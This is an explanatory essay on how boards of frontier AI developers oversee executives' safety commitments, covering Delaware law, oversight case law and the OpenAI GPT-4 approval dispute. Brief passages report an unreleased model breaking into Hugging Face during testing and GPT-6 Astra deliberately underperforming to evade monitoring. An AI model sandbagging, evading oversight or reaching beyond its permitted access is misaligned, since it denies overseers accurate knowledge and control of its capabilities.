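# Board oversight of frontier AI developers and the enforceability of executive safety commitments

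## Who decides on safety at an AI company, and what makes a promise binding

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their executives have made many safety commitments, which are promises that the company will do or not do something to limit harm from its AI systems. Some of these commitments appear in published policies. Others were made in conversation, with no agreed written record. These are called spoken assurances, a term that also covers factual claims about safety made in the same way. Board oversight means that a company's directors find out whether executives keep their commitments, and act when they do not.

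The subject drew wide attention on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic became a publicly traded company in the week of the firing's third anniversary, and its new stockholders faced the same uncertainty about who can stop an AI company from taking a risk. The answer depends on who makes the decision and on the legal form of the promise.

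### What directors do and what they leave to executives

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a company's business or directs the people who do. Directors act by vote, and unless the company's own rules differ, a majority of them must attend and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a meeting, and three of those four can pass a motion. One director alone cannot give the company orders, and neither can stockholders, who elect directors but, as Open Casebook explains, have no right to run the business day to day.

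Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual arrangement, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership team, most importantly the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage the employees. The safety researchers who test a model therefore work for the chief executive, who also controls their budget and much of what the directors read.

Independent directors are not company executives and usually have other careers. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* (2024) announced a safety committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members included the chief executive of Quora and a retired army general. Expertise like Kolter's helps a director ask better questions, but the evidence stays inside the company. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reported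 a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for the company's coding agent, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as an earlier model. To check that figure, a director would need the tasks, the flagging system and staff who understand both, all of which management controls. Delaware law protects directors who honestly rely on what officers report.

### Three kinds of company

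OpenAI is a business controlled by a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must pursue its charitable purpose, and generally only a state attorney general can enforce that duty on the public's behalf. Since October 2025 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has held about 26% of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can also appoint and remove all of the commercial company's directors, so its control does not depend on that stake. The two boards overlap heavily. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

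Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance several interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists these as the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial arm has had the same legal form since 2025. This form widens what directors may pursue, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) notes, but doesn't fix how much weight they must give safety. It also gives few people standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, to enforce the balancing duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), only stockholders with at least 2%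 of the shares can sue, or, at a listed company, those with $2 million of stock if that is less. At a company worth $100 billion, stockholders would need $2 billion of stock to sue before a listing and $2 million after it. Anthropic's listing therefore allowed many more investors to sue, though members of the public without shares still can't. Anthropic also has its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can appoint a majority of the directors.

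Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside Alphabet, a listed group whose directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and other operations. The lab's specialist safety bodies sit below Alphabet's board. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that analyzes risks from artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. It works with an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council. The lab has since added a governance section to its safety policy, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Alphabet's stockholders can vote on its directors but have no separate vote on who supervises the lab.

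### From a test result to the boardroom

Large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets out who decides. Staff test a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Staff send reports on capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the directors' committee that can require safety changes or halt a release, gets "visibility" into the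 process and can demand reports. The full board can reverse the decision.

Reports to the board can omit a model's abilities because tests measure only what testers manage to draw out of it. In the public log of changes to its framework, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, though it thought a large underestimate unlikely. OpenAI had a more serious failure in 2026, when an unreleased model that it was not monitoring broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. No report could have warned the directors about an ability that the staff had missed. Models can also hide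 their abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Executives also decide who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute. A board would ordinarily learn of such a change from the managers who made it.

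Doubts can also be lost at the next stage, the panel. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee appoints the panel's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The chair makes any final decision the panel needs, so a split panel can send up a single recommendation. OpenAI commits to documenting the panel's decisions and reasoning, which gives later investigators a record made at the time. But the chief executive can also decide without the panel, and then there may be no recommendation to record.

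Directors receive a summary of the long technical file that reaches the chief executive. A director who hears that "the panel was comfortable" has only secondhand knowledge, having neither attended the panel's meeting nor seen the tests. The membership of the committee that receives the summary also matters. When OpenAI first formed the SSC, Altman, who had the final say on releases, was one of the committee's four leading members (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI made the committee independent later that year.

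It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's framework does require the board and the Trust to approve a decision in one case, when the argument for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

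Directors would depend less on executives if they had a second source of information. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This will help the board more if the assessors' findings reach directors unedited.

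An internal process can still stop a release when doing so is expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model "didn't quite meet the bar," in words quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit but objected that a business with strong financial reasons to release a model should not be the one to judge it. His objection matters even to readers who trust OpenAI's current managers, because other people or a competitor may make the next decision.

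### One promise in eight forms

If a chief executive promises that "no model is released before the safety panel has approved it" and then releases a model while the panel is still reviewing it, the consequences depend on the form of the promise.

| Form of the promise | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Remedy for the early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurance to a director | The chief executive, at any moment | The board; a court only in special cases | Dismissal; occasionally money |
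| Statement in the board's minutes | The chief executive, by announcing a new plan | The board | Dismissal, with better proof |
| Internal policy | Whoever issued it, usually management | Managers and the board | Discipline or dismissal |
| Published policy | The company | The board; regulators or investors if the text misled people | Lost reputation; penalties or damages for deception |
| Corporate charter | Directors and stockholders, by vote | Stockholders or the company | Court order against the release; claims against officers |
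| Contract | Both parties together | The other party | Damages; sometimes a court order |
| Undertaking to a regulator | The company with the regulator's consent | The regulator | Whatever the document provides, often a court order |
| Statute | The legislature | A public agency; private people if the law allows | Fines, orders, sometimes criminal penalties |

Delaware law requires an officer to record the board's proceedings. If the minutes include a chief executive's safety commitment, a later dispute over its wording, such as whether "approved" meant only "looked at," is easier to settle. The commitment is still only a statement of intent. If the directors vote to adopt it as a rule, it becomes an instruction to management, but a majority can withdraw that instruction at the next meeting.

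An internal policy binds staff more than it binds the chief executive, and its exceptions matter as much as its rules. OpenAI's framework, which is also public, includes a panel much like the one in the example, but the chief executive may act without it. The early release would therefore not breach the framework.

Publishing a safety commitment lets outsiders notice a breach, but the company can still rewrite the commitment. Anthropic issued eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. After finishing one round of tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed, it extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. That reason may be sensible, but nobody outside the company could have held it to three months. OpenAI's rule for Critical models appeared stricter, requiring the company to halt further development until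 it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after pausing work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Sixteen days later, it released Astra as its first Critical model, with stronger protections. The rule allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and the framework let OpenAI decide whether they were adequate.

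A charter is harder to change, but few founders put operating rules there. The Delaware Code lets a company state its purpose simply as "any lawful act or activity." If the panel rule were in the charter, a stockholder could ask a court to stop the release. A broad purpose such as "responsible" development would be much harder for a court to enforce, since directors could argue that they had weighed the risks and found the release responsible.

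A contract protects whoever signed it. A hospital group that bought access to the model on condition of panel approval could sue if the model were released without it, but the group could also waive the condition in return for a discount. If the unreviewed model worked well, the group's damages would be close to zero. Patients would normally have no standing to sue. An attorney general who has obtained an undertaking from the company acts for the public, but may also choose not to enforce it. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general is an undertaking of this kind, and it gives the SSC its explicit authority to halt releases.

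Only a statute binds a company that never agreed to the rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that when the model came out, the US government's pre-release review was voluntary and explicitly did not amount to clearance, and the European Commission could evaluate a model only once it was on the market. Neither arrangement would have caught the early release in the example before it happened. A legislature can also penalize a company for breaking its own published policy, but the company still decides what that policy says.

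### When a spoken promise binds in law

A spoken promise can be a contract. US law generally requires an offer, an acceptance, reasonably definite terms and consideration, which means that each side gives something in exchange. If an investor says "I will put in $10 million if you keep to the panel rule," and a chief executive with authority to bind the company agrees, the two may have a contract even with nothing in writing. There are two common obstacles to enforcing it. Some kinds of agreement need a signed document, including those that cannot be performed within a year. And if the parties later sign a full investment agreement, it will often contain a clause stating that it is their entire agreement, which usually makes the earlier spoken promise unenforceable.

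Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding even if the other side gave nothing in exchange. The standard test comes from Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute. The person making the promise should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act or hold back from acting, it must have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy to what justice requires. Delaware courts also require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Suppose a safety researcher turns down a better-paid job because the chief executive has promised to keep the panel rule. After the early release, the researcher might recover some of the lost pay if a judge accepts that the promise was definite and the reliance reasonable. A court would be very unlikely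 to order the company to withdraw the model.

A director who heard the same words is in a weaker legal position, because directors already owe the company their attention and their votes and so give nothing new in exchange for the assurance. They may well have relied on it, for example by approving a budget, but any loss falls on the company or the public. A false report that "the panel has approved this model" is a statement of fact rather than a promise, so the law treats it as misrepresentation or as a breach of the officer's duties. The claim again usually belongs to the company, which sues only if a majority of the board agrees or a stockholder wins the right to sue on its behalf.

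A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving a contract, reliance or financial loss, so dismissal is usually the only remedy available to a misled director. It still requires a majority vote, and a director who cannot get one can record an objection in the minutes or resign. Even a majority that removes the chief executive cannot recall a model that is already in use. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can then generally remove the directors who voted for the dismissal, with or without cause.

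## What Delaware law asks of directors who rely on executives

A board can dismiss an executive who has misled it, but two rules of Delaware law determine whether the directors are liable for having believed the executive. Good-faith reliance protects directors who honestly accept what officers and experts report to them. The duty of oversight requires directors to set up a way of learning about serious risks and to act on warnings. A director can honestly believe every report and still breach the duty of oversight if the board never arranged to receive reports on serious risks.

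### Taking an officer's word

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements that its officers, employees or board committees present to it. Directors may also rely on outside advisers if they reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the adviser was chosen for the company with reasonable care. The section does not require a written report, so a chief executive's remark at a board meeting can protect a director as well as a signed memorandum can, provided the director can later prove what the chief executive said. The words "presented to the corporation" fit a remark to the whole board better than one made privately to a single director.

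A director who knows that a statement is false, or who suspects it and avoids finding out, is not relying on it in good faith. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, describes the defense as one for directors who rely reasonably as well as honestly, which would exclude a belief that no sensible director could have held. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that even a conscientious director may get less than full protection because of how the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, had described Section 141(e) in *Rural Metro*. Directors also cannot use the defense if they never discussed a product's safety, because they have no report to rely on.

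The rule also covers nonprofits, because section 141(j) applies all of section 141 to corporations without stock unless their charters provide otherwise. A director of OpenAI's nonprofit can therefore rely on an officer's statement on the same terms as a director of Anthropic, unless the nonprofit's charter changes those terms.

### The duty of oversight

Lawyers call a suit over failed oversight a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark International. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach their duty of oversight by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system. They can also breach it by consciously failing to monitor an existing system or respond to its warnings, which courts call red flags. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes the doctrine as "structured around information." Judges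 look at what information the board arranged to receive and what it did with that information, and much less at whether its decisions turned out well.

Either kind of breach requires bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness, is not enough. This matters in practice because a company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith. As Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains, directors with such a clause can still be held liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.

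Proving what directors knew is hard, and stockholders need substantial evidence of it before they can question anyone under oath. The claim belongs to the company, so stockholders can take it over only if they set out specific facts showing that the board cannot judge the matter impartially, usually because a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, repeated the Caremark case's description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Few claims reach trial. An $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, and an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog suggested this was perhaps the first such trial of a public company director. The parties settled on the second day.

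### Ice cream and aircraft

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the doctrine. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had on sale, closed its plants for months and, as Mondaq recounts, needed rescue financing that heavily diluted its stockholders. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, but the stockholder who sued found no mention of them in the board's minutes.

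The trial judge dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had some food-safety controls and, in the judge's view, the stockholder was really complaining that they had not worked. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed, as Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* recounts. Managers had handled food safety, but the directors had no system of their own for hearing about it. They had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had given them some favorable news and withheld reports that were much worse. Blue Bell also argued that it had complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) highlights the justices' answer that formal compliance did not show that the board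 was monitoring anything. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream company, so the board had to oversee it more rigorously than lesser risks.

Boeing's directors, by contrast, heard from management often. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Both times, software that relied on a single fragile sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. When stockholders sued, the judge, Morgan Zurn, had to take their specific allegations as true at that early stage.

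According to those allegations, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors a week after the Indonesian crash. In a half-page email, he told them, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe," and did not mention the software. At about that time, the US aviation regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own analysis reached the same conclusion. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, and Muilenburg assured the board that the article was "categorically false." The directors' first call about the crash was optional, and nobody took minutes. In February 2019 they decided to put off any investigation, and the second aircraft crashed less than two weeks later.

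Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board, but it was made up of managers and had no link to the directors, and none of the employees' complaints about the 737 MAX reached the directors. Zurn found that the directors had "passively accepted management's assurances and opinions." Muilenburg sent updates when he chose to, and the board had asked for none of them. Zurn also explained that directors who receive no warnings are entitled to assume officers are doing their jobs only if the company has a working reporting system.

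The evidence of bad faith came partly from the emails of Arthur Collins, the director who had pushed hardest for change. Five days after the second crash, he proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. He recalled that at another company where he had served, every board meeting began with product safety. Zurn took his emails as a sign that the directors knew what they should have had in place. Boeing's stockholders settled before trial for a payment of $237.5 million to the company and changes that included a permanent safety committee of independent directors.

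### Officers owe the duty too

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against McDonald's former head of human resources arising from allegations of sexual misconduct and a bad workplace culture. The court held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to gather information and to report red flags to the board. Stanford Law School applies this to the chief technology officer who designs an AI system and to the executive who approves its training plan. If a head of safety learned that a model had been released without the required review, staying silent could breach this duty even if the board never asked.

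Directors benefit because executives have their own duty to share the information they hold. But stockholders may struggle to enforce that duty. In the 2021 Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claim against the company's officers because the stockholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing the officers itself.

### The second Boeing case

Boeing's new arrangements were tested in January 2024, when a panel filling an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Stockholders sued again, and the court dismissed all their claims on August 13, 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). This time the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years.

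The stockholders filled 95 pages with reports the directors had received and treated nearly every one as a red flag. Zurn objected that this would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag must show "a need to act so clear" that directors who ignore it knowingly disregard their duty, and it must point to the kind of misconduct that later caused the harm. One set of reports concerned workers who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. The problem did not improve between 2021 and 2023, but Zurn found it sufficient that managers were working on it and told the board so.

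*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) contrasts this with *Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank. In that case, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick accepted a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag and held that several weaker warnings could add up to one. The bank's directors had not ignored the problem, but they had let an unlawful practice continue for a year and a half while they looked for ways to replace the revenue. The facts differ enough for both rulings to stand. Still, a board that holds regular safety meetings now has a strong defense in Delaware, even if the meetings accomplish little.

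### When a chief executive reports that the panel has approved a model

Suppose a chief executive tells the board that the company's safety panel has approved a new model, and the directors let the release go ahead. They later learn that the panel had not finished its review. (OpenAI's directors faced a similar question about approvals for GPT-4.) If this was an isolated statement and nothing contradicted it, section 141(e) gives the directors a good defense, because they believed what an officer told them about a matter within the officer's job. The officer's account can be enough even if the officer did not attend the panel's meeting.

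The directors are in a much weaker position if such remarks are all they get. They resemble Boeing's board in 2018, and a panel that reports only to management resembles Boeing's Safety Review Board. To meet the duty of oversight, directors need a standing arrangement, such as a committee with model safety in its written mandate, a regular agenda item, and a rule that management must send them the panel's decisions without being asked. Staff with safety concerns need a way to reach directors too. Zurn stressed in 2021 that the failings in *Marchand* are not a compulsory checklist, so a board may design a different system if it makes a genuine attempt at oversight.

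No Delaware case lists the questions a director must ask about a particular release. A careful director would ask for the panel's written decision and check which version of the model the panel reviewed, when it met, what conditions it set and whether any member dissented. "Approved" might mean approved only for a small trial, or approved on condition that engineers first fix a fault, which they have not yet done. The director could also speak briefly with the panel's chair, without the chief executive present, to get a firsthand account of the decision.

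The minutes should record both the executive's assurance and the directors' questions, because stockholders' lawyers will rely on the company's documents to build their case. Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* reports that in the second Boeing case, Zurn confined the stockholders to the company's books and records at the opening stage. Weil (2021) pointed out that in the first case, the judge had found it reasonable to infer that facts helpful to the directors did not exist if they were missing from the company's documents. If directors question a chief executive closely but keep no record, a judge may therefore infer that they asked nothing.

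A missing approval form is a weak warning by itself, since someone may have misfiled it. It becomes serious if the chief executive cannot produce the form on request, or if a panel member tells a director that the review is still under way. A regulator's letter alleging that the company skipped a legally required assessment would be a stronger warning still. Under Zurn's 2026 reasoning, a general report that testers are short of time would probably count as an ordinary business problem. McCormick's approach makes it easier to treat a departing researcher's complaint as a warning, especially if other signs support it.

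Directors lose the protection of section 141(e) once they know that an executive's statement is false, or see a clear warning and choose not to follow it up. They then have to respond, for example by demanding the record or delaying the release. The response does not have to succeed, because Delaware judges presume that directors chose it in good faith. Losing the protection does not by itself make a director liable. A director who carelessly overlooked an obvious contradiction may have no reliance defense and still owe no damages, because the charter excuses carelessness and the stockholders cannot prove bad faith. Delaware law therefore sets a much lower standard for avoiding liability than a board should set for itself before it releases a dangerous model.

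### Does the duty cover catastrophic AI risk?

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026. Lawyers are instead drawing analogies to earlier oversight cases involving an ice cream maker and an aircraft manufacturer.

The fullest case that the duty applies comes from Stanford Law School and concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code or training so that later versions are better at changing themselves. The argument is that if a company's main products depend on such a system, keeping it safe and controllable is as central to that company as food safety was to Blue Bell. Directors would not need to understand the architecture, but they would have to require managers to log the system's changes, keep human approval over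 the sensitive ones and report on both. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) draws a similar comparison for companies that run much of their business through AI agents. Their boards may be in the same position as Blue Bell's if they have no system for learning about the agents' risks.

The opposing view starts from a distinction that Delaware judges have drawn repeatedly. Directors have no discretion to break the law, so courts can hold them to it, but how much danger to accept in a lawful business is a matter of judgment that courts are reluctant to second-guess. The Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim brought against SolarWinds' directors after hackers used the company's software to break into thousands of customers' networks, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. In a 2026 case about B. Riley Financial, the court held that oversight concerns a company's internal compliance and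 not the detection of other people's misconduct (Sultanian, 2026, *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*). On that reasoning, a suit over criminals who used a model to design a weapon would be harder to win than one over a developer that skipped a legally required test.

The disagreement is largely about why the risks in *Marchand* and the first Boeing case were mission critical. Both products could kill their users, and both were subject to detailed safety regulation. Supporters of a wide duty emphasize the danger, while skeptics emphasize the regulation. The skeptics read the decided cases better, but they cannot rule the claim out. In 2026 Zurn described red flags as signs that a company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma," and the judge in the SolarWinds case could imagine liability for business risk alone in an extreme case.

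Legislation makes the distinction less important. Stanford's article notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the developers it covers to publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks. A board that ignored evidence of a breach would be ignoring a legal violation, whatever a court thought of the underlying danger. The article also acknowledges that poor governance is not enough to show bad faith. Its strongest example of bad faith is a board that was warned by its advisers that a design would make a system impossible to monitor, but went ahead without demanding adequate controls.

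### Who can sue the directors

A stockholder with a small holding can bring an oversight claim, because the thresholds of 2% or $2 million apply only to suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. The stockholder must generally have owned shares when the failure happened, so an investor who first bought Anthropic stock at the November 2026 listing could not bring an oversight claim over a failure in 2024. Investors who relied on misleading public statements have a separate claim under securities law.

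Money recovered in an oversight suit normally goes to the company. Zurn acknowledged in 2021 that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the suit concerned the billions of dollars Boeing had lost. However badly a board had behaved, stockholders would have no loss to recover if an AI model injured strangers but cost its developer nothing.

As a stockholder, OpenAI's foundation could in principle sue the commercial company's directors, but it would largely be suing its own board members. Other stockholders could try to sue instead.

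Suits against the foundation's own directors usually fall to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Section 141(j) substitutes a nonprofit's members for stockholders, but many charities have no members with legal rights, and donors and employees usually lack standing too. An attorney general does not have to own shares or prove that the board is incapable of suing, and can act to protect a charity's purpose even if the charity has lost no money. The public generally cannot force an attorney general to bring a case.

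## OpenAI's charter and what its board was told about GPT-4, 2018 to 2023

In 2018, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, it published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that included its most ambitious safety commitment. Despite its name, the Charter was a policy that OpenAI could rewrite, not the corporate charter it had filed with the state.

### The promise to stop competing

The charter concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI worried that developers would race to build AGI and leave too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements," but said a typical trigger might be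 a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Suppose a rival laboratory had told OpenAI in 2022 that it would probably build AGI by 2024. OpenAI's executives would have judged whether the rival shared their values, took safety seriously and had made a believable forecast. Even if they accepted all of this, the two companies would have had to negotiate an agreement, and OpenAI could have refused the terms without clearly breaking its promise. It also had a reason to keep competing, since the same charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge of AI. The rival could not have sued for breach of contract, because it had given nothing in exchange for the promise. OpenAI's directors could have ordered the executives to comply or dismissed them, but the charter did not specify who would decide that the promise applied.

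OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first, and that person can normally sue if the fiduciary does not, but humanity as a whole cannot sue. An attorney general could have enforced the nonprofit's legal purpose and might have cited the charter as evidence of what that purpose meant, but would have struggled to get a court order based on such a loosely worded clause.

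The clause may also have become harder to honor after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued the company, argues that the deal broke with its founding principles. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers allege that Microsoft halved a planned $2 billion investment, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize." Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its money. OpenAI says the promise survived. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written after the deal, cited both the clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The filing supports the view that OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep competing, but not that Microsoft could have stopped it from helping a rival. That would depend on what the contract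 allowed OpenAI to share and with whom.

Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles, issued that April, no longer included the commitment to step aside. Altman had written earlier that month that the answer to AGI's corrupting influence was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring." The old clause addressed the danger of a race by having OpenAI help a single safer leader, whereas Altman now wanted no single leader.

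### The Deployment Safety Board

The charter set up no procedure for checking a model before release. OpenAI and Microsoft created one in 2021 with the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which was a joint review panel and not a board of directors. Microsoft (2023) described the DSB's work in a submission to the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, required before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff documented in detail how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, for example by having testers try to make the model misbehave. The DSB reviewed this documentation and the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of its own product.

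Each review should therefore have left a record made at the time. Microsoft did not name the panel's members in this account or describe any reports from the panel to OpenAI's directors. The membership would show whether Altman knew the panel's decisions firsthand, which matters for judging what he later told the directors.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were two of the outside directors who later voted to dismiss Altman. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), both were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. The board tried to add an AI safety expert but deadlocked for a year over whom to choose. In testimony that Heath published, Toner said that Altman contributed significantly to the deadlock and generally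 proposed candidates with a commercial startup background.

Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Toner said the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also said that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry," with no clear-cut way to test for safety. Directors in that position could not redo the panel's work, but they could find out whether it had taken place if management gave them accurate reports. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra.

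By the time the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they had four complaints about what he had told them, or failed to tell them, about OpenAI's products and finances. The complaints differ in kind. Directors can check a false statement against a record. An omission counts against an executive only if the executive knew the fact and had reason to think the board needed it. Showing a misunderstanding requires explaining what each side thought the words meant.

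### Three enhancements and one approval

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to its board in the summer of 2022, before releasing the model publicly in March 2023. The fullest account of what followed the demonstration comes from Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who drew on insiders for a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes her account as saying that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to TBPN Digest, Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had approved only one.

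McCauley later supported part of this account under oath. A lawyer asked her whether Altman's statement that the safety board had approved all three enhancements was one of the incidents behind his dismissal. In the extract that Heath published, she replied, "Yes, that was a factor." Her answer is good evidence that the episode influenced the directors, but weaker evidence of Altman's exact words because the lawyer supplied the description. Toner had already made a broader accusation on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions," as Silicon UK reported.

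OpenAI's reply to the podcast did not address the three enhancements. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* quotes Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after the dismissal. He said that an independent review had found the directors' decision was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security." Taylor's claim is about why the board acted, so Altman's statement about the approvals could still have been false. The directors could have fired him because they no longer believed him, without thinking that GPT-4 was dangerous.

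At the trial in May 2026, Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he refused to concede he had been fired for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. These general denials do not explain why he would have believed that the panel had approved all three enhancements.

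Altman might have been honestly mistaken. Panel members might have told him informally that they had no objections, he might have treated a conditional approval as final, or a subordinate might have given him the wrong information. To determine whether he lied, an investigator would want the minutes of the board meeting, the panel's dated decision on each enhancement and any messages Altman had received about them. If the directors remember his statement correctly, the evidence indicates that it was false but doesn't establish that he knew it was. If he misunderstood, he would need to identify what he had misunderstood.

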